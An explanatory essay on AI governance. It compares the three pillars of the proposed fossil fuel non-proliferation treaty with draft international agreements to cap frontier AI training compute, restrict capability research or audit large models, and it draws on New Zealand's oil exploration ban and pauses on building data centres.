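# The fossil fuel treaty's three pillars as a template for an AI agreement

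## What the fossil fuel treaty proposes

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement on coal, oil and gas. Its supporters describe three pillars, under which member countries would stop opening new mines and fields, close existing ones on an agreed timetable, and support the workers and states that lose income. An agreement to restrain advanced AI would also have to deal with new projects, systems already running, and the people who lose out when the work stops. The fossil fuel proposal is therefore a reasonable template to try for AI, though parts of it may not fit.

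The treaty is what economists call a supply-side policy, which limits how much of a harmful product companies produce rather than how much people use. Climate diplomacy has mostly tried to reduce use. The 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, does not limit how much coal, oil or gas anyone may extract.

### A design borrowed from nuclear arms control

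*Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2019) models its proposal on the three pillars of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments negotiated between 1965 and 1968 and which 191 states have signed. The first pillar is non-proliferation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the fossil fuel treaty would similarly halt the exploitation of new reserves. The second is disarmament, which nuclear-armed states promise to work towards. Its fossil fuel equivalent would be the planned decline of existing mines, fields and other infrastructure. The third is peaceful use, under which nuclear states share civil nuclear technology with the rest. The fossil fuel treaty would instead provide poorer countries with money and technology for clean energy.

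Proponents of a fossil fuel treaty admire the nuclear treaty's structure and the speed with which Cold War rivals agreed on it. They are more wary of its record, since the nuclear powers have disarmed slowly and a state can easily leave the treaty. They also point out that the nuclear powers already had the weapons and had every reason to keep others from getting them, whereas most countries own at least some coal, oil or gas. A fossil fuel treaty has to persuade owners to leave their own property in the ground, which is much more to ask than that countries without nuclear weapons not acquire them.

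The third pillar has broadened since 2019. In Newell and Simms's version, it concerns poorer countries' access to clean energy. Workers come up under the second pillar, and any help they get (severance pay, retraining, regional development programmes) is left to national governments. *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, a later guest post by Newell, Van Asselt and Daley on the campaign's website, calls the third pillar "a global just transition", meaning support for workers, regions and countries that lose income when an industry winds down. The campaign's own *Just Transition Briefing*, published by the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, uses the same division. The change matters for any comparison with AI because the third pillar now covers miners in rich countries as well as poor countries that never got to drill.

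### Why a ban on new fields falls short

The case for the second pillar rests on the carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding a given temperature limit. Such a budget exists because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have put into the air. According to News.at's *CO2-Emissionen steigen*, an Austrian news report on the 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, the 1.5°C limit leaves at most 150 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from the research network that compiles the Global Carbon Budget, projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. At that rate, the remaining budget would last about three and a half years.

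Oil Change International's *Sky's Limit Data Update* (2023) estimates that almost 60% of the coal, oil and gas in already developed fields and mines must stay unextracted if warming is to stop at 1.5°C, up from nearly 40% in 2018. These developed reserves therefore come to about two and a half times the carbon budget for 1.5°C. Oil and gas alone would exceed the budget by nearly 25%, so even if every coal mine closed tomorrow and no new fields were drilled, almost a fifth of existing oil and gas fields would have to shut early.

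Delay increases the share of reserves that must stay underground, even if no new sites open. If reserves are 250 units and the budget is 100, 60% must stay underground. Burning 40 units leaves 210 in the ground and 60 in the budget, which raises the share to 71%. Three more years of emissions have come out of the real budget since Oil Change International made its estimate, so the estimate probably understates the problem now.

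Oil Change International is a campaigning organisation, but there is a peer-reviewed study behind the series. The study is not independent, as Kelly Trout of the same organisation co-led it. *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, by Trout, Muttitt and colleagues, counts emissions site by site. It includes fields and mines under construction as well as those in operation, so "existing" means that someone has committed the money, whether or not extraction has begun. Earlier work had looked mainly at power stations and other equipment that burns fuel. The journal's publisher, in IOP Publishing's *Existing oil, gas and coal extraction sites need to be closed down*, reports that the emissions locked in at wells and mines may be larger than those from such equipment. The study does not say which sites should close, because that depends on fairness between countries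 and within them.

Delegates at COP31, the United Nations' 2026 climate talks, formally acknowledged for the first time that the world will pass the 1.5°C limit, according to NHPR's *Climate change talks fall apart in final hours over fossil fuels* (2026). If governments accepted a higher limit, the carbon budget would grow and more of today's fields could keep producing until they ran out. How much the second pillar requires therefore depends on the limit governments choose, and scientists can tell them only the consequences of each choice.

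### What each pillar does for the others

Newell and Simms say outright that non-proliferation cannot last without disarmament. One reason is the carbon budget, and another is political. A ban on new fields alone would preserve the advantage of the countries that drilled first. They would keep selling oil while latecomers left theirs in the ground, so it is hard to see why a latecomer would sign.

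A phase-out without a ban fails because new fields would replace the old ones. It may even backfire. Newell and Simms discuss the "green paradox", the worry that owners who expect a future limit will extract as fast as they can before their reserves become stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value because a rule or a market change prevents their use. Part of their answer is that the first countries to close mines would do so only if those due to act later do not raise production in the meantime. They also expect a credible limit to raise the expected price of fossil fuels and so draw investment into clean energy. That seems right, but the higher price would also reward producers outside the treaty, so Newell and Simms want it to become global over time.

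The 2026 figures cast doubt on whether clean energy can cut emissions enough without restrictions on fossil fuel supply. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, but it projects that fossil emissions will fall by only 0.4%. Part of that fall comes from a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil, which the project attributes to the energy shock of the Iran conflict. New clean energy has mostly been covering growth in demand and has barely begun to displace fossil fuels.

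Many governments cannot afford the first two pillars without the third. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* describes low- and middle-income countries that expand extraction to pay interest on their debts. This is an advocate's account, but it is plausible, because a government with debt payments due in dollars will be slow to close wells that earn them.

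### The machinery

Countries need to know who holds which fossil fuel reserves before they can share out cuts. Newell and Simms propose a world register of reserves, which the International Energy Agency or a UN body would compile from the reports of national energy ministries. Independent assessors would value each country's reserves so that negotiators could compare sacrifices, but the valuation would not entitle any country to compensation. Newell and Simms think checking compliance would be easier than in most climate policy. The sites are large, fairly few and visible to satellites, and the firms that run them already measure their output for tax. For harder cases, they point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows a state to trigger an inspection of another state it suspects of cheating.

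Countries would act in an order set by their ability to pay, the current emissions from their own reserves, and their historical emissions. Members of the OECD, which are mostly rich economies, would go first, along with Russia. Large emitters such as China, India, Brazil and Indonesia would follow on longer timetables, and poorer countries would act later. A rich country's commitments would also cover the fields its companies own overseas, so it could not avoid them by moving production abroad.

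Newell and two other academics give figures for the phase-out, taken from existing research. The richest producers would cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and end it by 2034. The poorest would cut output by 14% by 2030 and end it by 2050. Coal mining would end in 2030 in developed countries and in 2040 in developing ones. The campaign has not adopted these figures as its position, and governments are far from making such cuts. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, they plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as the 1.5°C limit allows.

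Newell and Simms propose a Global Transition Fund that would spend money on clean energy where people most need it. The money would come from subsidies that now go to fossil fuels, and perhaps from a global carbon tax. They concede that such transfers always meet resistance, and experience since then supports this. In 2024 governments agreed to eventually provide developing countries with $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance, but according to NHPR about $136.7 billion was delivered that year, roughly a tenth of that amount. Governments have promised this part of the treaty in some form and then failed to pay for it more often than any other part.

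Countries would report what they produce, what they plan to produce, which projects are under development and how they support the industry. Newell and colleagues describe a range of responses to countries that fall short. The mildest are action plans, financial help and training for officials, which suit poor countries that want to comply but cannot. The harshest are the loss of membership benefits and trade measures. A clause against backsliding would bar governments from weakening their targets, and regular reviews would check whether national efforts add up to enough.

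The treaty's terms are not settled. In 2026 the campaign published six briefings on what a treaty might contain, covering its scope, principles, commitments, transparency and compliance, and how negotiations might start. In *Treaty Options Papers*, Derler, van Asselt and colleagues lay out the choices and collect precedents from other treaties, but do not recommend a particular outcome.

The paper on commitments matters most here because it shows that "no new fossil fuels" can mean many different promises. A commitment can be binding or not. It can also be an obligation of conduct, which requires a government to take a step such as refusing licences for new mines, or an obligation of result, which requires it to reach a figure such as half of today's output by a given year. An obligation of conduct is easy to check but may achieve little if existing mines increase production. An obligation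 of result addresses output directly, but a government can miss the target for years and still claim to be trying.

Production targets could also be absolute (a set quantity), relative (a reduction against a baseline) or nationally determined (each government chooses its own). Other possible commitments include financial targets, technical standards, taxes, emissions trading, duties to publish information, and trade measures against countries that stay outside the treaty. The paper on scope also discusses how much of the chain from exploration and financing to trade and consumption the treaty should cover, and whether its duties could bind companies as well as states. A drafter of an AI agreement would face nearly all of these choices, starting with whether to ban an activity or cap a quantity.

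As of late November 2026, no treaty text exists. Thirty countries had joined the initiative by 18 November, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı* (2026). COP31 ended on 22 November without an overall agreement after a dispute over whether its text should mention fossil fuels.

There is no treaty to sign yet, although Anadolu's report refers to countries signing it. Joining commits a government to help develop the treaty, but not to close a mine or refuse a drilling licence. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31* page, the group still has to win a formal mandate to negotiate, and a conference in July 2027 is the place to pursue it. That conference is part of the Santa Marta process, a separate and wider coalition. Colombia, one of the coalition's founders, has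 left it, as PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports. The initiative describes its thirty members as nations of the Global South, so they do not include the wealthy producers that would have to cut first.

### Putting the same questions to AI

Applying the pillars to AI requires a few terms. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and software agents is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights. Thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of text and other data, often for months, and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's performance. Inference is the use of the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights for anyone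 to download, and these models are usually called open-weight.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as single additions or multiplications. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 317 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand such chips working together without loss would finish it in under twelve days. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. Developers usually get there by frontier scaling, which means using more computation, data and money than before. As the frontier advances, a model can fall behind it within months.

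Newell and Simms wrote about coal, oil and gas, and the analogy to AI is not theirs. Under the first pillar, the closest equivalent to a new oil field is a training run meant to produce a model more capable than any before it. Under the second, the equivalents of producing fields are the models already in service, the copies of their weights, and the data centres that run them. Under the third, those who need support might be employees and investors of AI companies, businesses that have built their work around a model, and countries that agree to stay behind the leaders.

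The carbon budget is the first part of the treaty that is hard to apply to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of warming whoever emits it, so negotiators can use one number for the whole treaty and calculate how far existing fields would exceed it. FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, which is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. They become a worse guide each year because algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of computation yields) keeps rising. An AI agreement could still set a limit in FLOP, but negotiators would have to justify the figure on other grounds and expect to revise it.

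Other parts of the scheme may apply better to AI, and we can test this by asking the same questions about any restraint on AI as about the treaty. Does it stop an activity, a quantity, or only the next and largest project? What already exists, and does the restraint cover it? Who loses, and does anyone owe them support? What replaces the thing given up? Solar power can replace coal because its electricity runs the same refrigerator, but whether anything can replace a more capable AI model depends on what people wanted it for and whether existing models or some other method would do.

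## A draft agreement that caps AI training

The most detailed draft agreement to halt frontier scaling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can build it safely. They think learning to do so could take decades, and that building it sooner could kill everyone.

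The draft borrows mainly from arms control, and its preamble follows that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its article on training still resembles the first pillar of the fossil fuel treaty, because it stops new projects and leaves existing ones alone. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and describe their numbers as best guesses.

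### The limits on training

Article IV would require each country to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether a company or the government conducts them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would need none.

The draft agreement also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training after a model's main training, for example to make it better at programming. Any additional training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so a company could not avoid the ban by scaling up a model it already has.

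To estimate the size of a run, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model trains on), and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

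6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about six times the ban line. To stay within the limit, a developer could keep the 70 billion parameters and use only 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep all the text and shrink the model to 11 billion parameters. If the full-size model already existed, its owner could train it on roughly another 240 billion tokens before reaching the post-training limit.

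Scher and colleagues set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A run of that size takes about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips would take two years, and the draft's chip articles would put any larger cluster under inspection.

A developer who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would first give the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The agency could test the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical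 technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Article IV thus caps the size of each project but not the number of projects. A similar rule for oil would do little to limit emissions, because a hundred small fields can emit as much carbon dioxide as one large one. But a hundred models each trained with 10²² FLOP are not together as capable as one trained with 10²⁴, so limiting individual training runs makes more sense than limiting individual oil fields.

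The rule depends on what counts as one run. The definitions do not explain how to treat a model that a developer trains further in several separate runs, each just below 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but adding up all the computation that goes into a model would be safer.

### Models already above the line

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. They mention the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit.

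The draft would let people keep using all of these models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and no government can recall every copy. A government can still stop further large-scale training, because that takes many chips in one place. Scher and colleagues also want to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they hope countries will accept a halt more readily if nobody has to switch anything off.

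The draft therefore has a first pillar but almost no second. Like a ban only on new oil fields, it would favour whoever started first. A company that trained a very large model before the agreement could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not train one as large. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage because a newcomer could run them, but they would not help it match a company that keeps its best weights private.

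Leaving existing models in use is safe only if those models are not dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought this was roughly true in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They add that if a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Checking what people are doing with a finished model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one.

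That judgement is now more than a year old, and developers have trained more capable models since. Delay makes the second pillar more important for both fossil fuels and AI. In AI's case, this is because each year of frontier scaling adds more powerful models to those the agreement would leave in use.

### Who sets the limits

An Executive Council would make the decisions, starting with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical agency's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The draft therefore starts with the two leading AI producers and gives other countries little say, which is almost the reverse of the fossil fuel campaign, which the wealthy producers have not joined.

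The agency's Director-General could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A conference of all member countries would review the agreement every three years.

An earlier draft by MIRI's researchers, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft has the same three FLOP limits, but more countries share the decisions.

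| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May go ahead if the agency does not reply or extend its review within 30 days | Need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
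| Training techniques | No approved list | Approved list above 10²² FLOP |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the council | Agency's decision, subject to a council member's veto |
| Amendments | Fail if any member country rejects them | Need consensus of the council |

The later version seems more realistic about who would sign. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let thirteen other governments outvote it on a technology it regards as vital to its security. Scher and colleagues also argue that requiring consensus keeps governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure.

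But consensus makes the limits just as hard to tighten. If the Director-General lowered the ban line and either country objected, the old line would return after thirty days. Under the September draft, a majority could keep the lower limit in place, although it could also raise it. This matters for an AI agreement because a fixed limit becomes weaker every year.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

A limit measured in FLOP is less stable than one measured in barrels of oil, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Better drilling may make a barrel of oil cheaper to extract, but burning it will still release the same amount of carbon dioxide.

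That figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and it is uncertain. Their central estimate is that the requirement halves about every eight months, but the margin of error runs from five to fourteen months, which means a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

The table below applies three rates to a training run at the ban line of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle columns show how large a run would have been needed to get the same result when the agreement began. The last column shows how long it takes for a run at the ban line to match what a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated compute for GPT-4, could achieve at the start.

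| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | Time to match 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 years |

A sixfold gain is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range but is useful as a pessimistic case. Even at the slowest rate, a limit that initially rules out a training run of GPT-4's size would in effect permit one about five years later. The resulting model would also be better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with older methods. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, developers could match the original GPT-4 with about 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2025.

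Scher and colleagues set the ban line below the size of the leading models' training runs partly to leave room for such progress, but the room is small. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a threefold gain in efficiency would bring a model of that quality under the line within a year.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, according to Ho and colleagues, which is around two years of progress at the usual rate. The agency could see from a gradual trend that its limit was out of date, but it might get no such warning of a discovery like the transformer. Developers can also improve a model's results without training it, for instance by writing better prompts or letting it compute for longer before it answers.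 A cap on training does not count the extra computation used to answer.

Negotiators have no obvious figure to start from, and without an equivalent of the carbon budget they cannot calculate the right one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals for international agreements and finds thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of these are thresholds for regulation rather than for a ban, so they are not strictly comparable, but the highest is ten thousand times the lowest.

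The proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who favour 10²¹ FLOP, want governments to meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months. The MIRI draft's conference, held every three years, would be far too slow by itself, since a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold over that time. The draft relies on its technical agency to act sooner.

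Repeatedly lowering the cap would make it harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the ban line would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to hold capability constant, not far above the point where monitoring now begins. The size of chip cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink at the same rate. The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s alone, and after three years the equivalent would be less than a single chip. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

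### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues propose stopping research that makes training more efficient. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop AI from improving. Capability comes from both computation and better methods, so a limit on computation alone would leave developers free to advance through better methods.

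Article VIII would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would let developers avoid inspection. The same article covers advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones.

The technical agency would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Countries would then have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. The September draft went further and restricted all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning, which trains systems on data.

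Each country would have a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of where they work now, and place auditors in certain organisations. The approved list of training techniques would also help, because if an inspector found an unfamiliar method in a training run, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

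The fossil fuel treaty does not need to restrict research. A government that closes an oil field can let geologists keep publishing papers, because no paper can make the oil in a closed field more harmful. An AI agreement that copied only the ban on new projects would fail within a few years, because new research would make the training it still allowed more dangerous.

#### Can governments police knowledge?

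An idea is much harder to inspect than a mine or an oil field. A government that finds an illegal mine can close it, but an idea can spread permanently after a single leak.

Scher and colleagues reply that few people are capable of advancing the frontier. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and think only hundreds are critical. Tracking a group that size seems feasible, and most researchers would probably obey the law. The largest projects also need many chips, which inspectors would be watching anyway.

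Beyond that group, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach unnoticed. That approach might need much less computation, and then the FLOP limits would not stop it.

The precedents for secrecy are mixed. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private person produces it. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used its arms export rules to hold back private development of cryptography until 1996. Cryptography now protects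 everyday web traffic, which suggests that a government can more easily delay the spread of a useful technique than prevent it.

The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, is a more encouraging case. The guidelines were voluntary, which suggests that scientists may accept limits on their own work if they share the fear behind them. Many AI researchers do not share MIRI's fear as strongly, and some would lose their careers under the agreement. MIRI proposes paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, partly so that countries outside the agreement would have to pay more to hire them.

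Countries outside the agreement are a further weakness. MIRI acknowledges that such a country could keep improving its methods until the coalition's advantage in chips no longer mattered, but expects this to take many years. If the coalition had a thousand times as much computing power, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would erase that lead in a little over six years. A country with few chips and few experts would probably progress more slowly than the whole field has, so MIRI's expectation is reasonable, but it depends on the coalition keeping most of the experts. MIRI therefore wants the draft's rules on research to apply abroad, so that researchers who break them risk arrest even if they move to a country that has not joined.

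A government that interviews scientists and monitors where they work could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they argue that superintelligence would create more, because perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a fair argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will be less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible and so sees the loss of freedom as certain and the benefit as speculative.

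A partly effective research ban could still be useful. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a run at the limit would match the GPT-4 figure after 7.4 years instead of 2.7. That would give governments time to adjust the limits and would make sudden changes less likely, but it would not make the cap permanent.

#### What useful science would lose

Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it. The exemption for particular applications is meant to ensure this. But researchers often do not know in advance how general a method will be. The transformer began in 2017 as a method for machine translation, which looks like a specific application, and then became the basis for nearly all general-purpose language models. Allowing that research would have let through one of the largest efficiency gains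 on record, but rules strict enough to stop it would also stop many projects that never had any wider effect.

The restrictions on chips have a more direct drawback. Scher and colleagues want to stop the design of more efficient chips partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. But more efficient chips would also make permitted uses of AI cheaper and reduce their demand for power, so an agreement modelled on climate policy would block one way of saving energy.

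The agreement could also slow the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for. The halt is supposed to last until researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe and other conditions are met. Some of this research changes how models learn, and a training method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The agency could allow such research under supervision, but it would have to judge each case, and the people best able to advise it would often be the ones asking for permission.

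### A treaty that audits large models

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder design, which they call a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also uses a threshold in FLOP, but a developer who crosses it would face audits instead of a ban. They do not suggest a number for the threshold, which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would choose and revise. The institutes could also add other measures to it.

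The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold periodically during development, with access to their inner workings. Private auditors could check whether the developer protects the weights from theft and has good procedures for managing risk. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would have to include the United States and China. It would not limit research.

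In fossil fuel terms, this is closer to requiring an environmental permit for each new field than to banning new fields. It would burden developers much less than the MIRI draft, so governments might agree to it sooner. It would also work better as training became more efficient, and nobody would have to decide which scientific papers were legal. An outdated threshold would let some dangerous models escape the audits, but the institutes would be examining what models can do and could see when to lower it.

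Some of the institutions the agreement would need already exist. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but five Chinese institutions together did similar work. The institutes would also need to trust each other's results, because a government may not let foreign testers examine its most sensitive models.

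The draft's main weakness is its tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the British institute's view that testing cannot currently certify a system as safe. Nuclear regulators can ask an operator to show that the chance of reactor core damage is below one in ten thousand per year, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model.

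This makes the burden of proof very important. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. A strict version of that standard would make the conditional treaty close to a ban, because hardly any frontier model could meet it with today's tests. Luca Righetti, who writes about testing, expects governments to need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. Under that standard most models would pass, including some that should not. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the first approach. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they let the institutes decide how much evidence is enough.

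Scher and colleagues object to any plan that waits for signs of danger, because by then the dangerous model already exists. Tests during training would catch some models before they were complete, but the company would already hold a file of weights that someone could steal or finish training elsewhere. The conditional treaty therefore depends on both its tests and its security audits working.

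## Bans on new oil exploration and on new data centres

To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors have to know what happens inside a data centre. A government can more easily refuse permission to build the data centre, just as it can refuse permission to look for oil. New Zealand did this with oil and gas in 2018. Several governments have since done it with data centres, usually for short periods and for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

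### New Zealand stops issuing permits

The New Zealand state owns the country's petroleum, so companies need its permission to explore for and extract oil and gas. In April 2018 Jacinda Ardern's government announced that it would grant no new offshore exploration permits, and Parliament passed the necessary law that November. According to *Crown Minerals (Petroleum) Amendment Bill*, an explanatory note from the business ministry (MBIE), new permits for prospecting, exploration and mining would be available only on land, and only in Taranaki, a region on the west coast of the North Island.

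For companies that already had permits, the New Zealand Parliament's *Crown Minerals (Petroleum) Amendment Act 2018* kept the old rules in force "as if the Amendment Act had not been enacted". These companies could still open new fields, because, as the New Zealand Law Society's *Crown Minerals (Petroleum) Amendment Bill introduced* explains, a company with an older offshore exploration permit could still get a mining permit to follow it. The government presented this as a strength, promising in Scoop's *Govt introduces bill to halt new offshore oil exploration* that existing permits would run their full course and that exploration would continue.

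New Zealand's law was therefore weaker than the fossil fuel treaty's first pillar, because it stopped only new exploration, while the treaty would stop new fields from opening. The ban was cheap because the state withheld only rights it had never promised to anyone, so it had none to revoke or buy back. But the ban could do little to reduce production for many years, since offshore fields commonly take a decade or so to go from exploration to production, and those already producing were exempt.

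A National-led coalition repealed the ban in 2025. While the original bill was still in committee, the National Party, then in opposition, had said it would repeal the law if it returned to government, according to The Hugo Group, which followed the bill through Parliament. The repeal had its final reading on 31 July, as RNZ's *Petroleum law passes, with a last minute twist* (2025) reports, and became law on 5 August, according to MBIE's *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025*. The act also changed the stated purpose of New Zealand's mining law from "manage" to "promote".

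New Zealand's parliament voted 68 to 54 to allow new offshore oil and gas exploration, according to EHN's *New Zealand greenlights new offshore oil and gas search despite climate pledges*, a summary of a Guardian report. The government argued that new drilling would steady energy supplies and prices. It had also set aside NZ$200 million to attract drillers and left the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, a group of governments that want to end oil and gas production. Companies could apply for new permits from September.

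A licence ban is easy to impose and to reverse, because the state only has to stop or resume issuing licences. Anyone who wanted to drill off New Zealand knew from the beginning that the ban might end if the government lost an election. A treaty would make reversal harder, but a government could still withdraw from it. New Zealand's seven-year ban still had some benefit, because undiscovered fields produced no emissions while it lasted.

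### Pauses to protect the grid

Singapore has already imposed and ended a pause on data centre growth. In 2019 the government told the industry that the pause was temporary and that it was needed because data centres use a great deal of land, water and energy on a small island with climate commitments. Some existing projects and expansions still went ahead, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

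Singapore ended its pause on new data centres in 2022 and began rationing new capacity instead. The Economic Development Board (EDB, 2023) announced about 80 megawatts (MW) for four operators after a contest that drew more than 20 bids. Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* describes a second contest, open until March 2026, which judged bidders partly on their value to the economy and their use of green energy.

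Singapore thus controlled how fast the industry grew at home and used the pause to design a better way of choosing projects, but it had less control over growth elsewhere. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* reports that scarce land, strict planning and environmental rules led technology companies to look across the border to Johor in Malaysia. The pause was only one of several causes. A data centre in Johor can train the same model as one in Singapore, so a purely local ban can protect local land and water, but it does almost nothing to reduce the risks of AI.

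Texas imposed a much larger pause in 2026. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection. They could approve no more until they had finished. Companies had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 gigawatts (GW) of new demand, around 90% of it for data centres. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) gives the grid's record peak demand as 91 GW, less than a fifth of what companies had requested.

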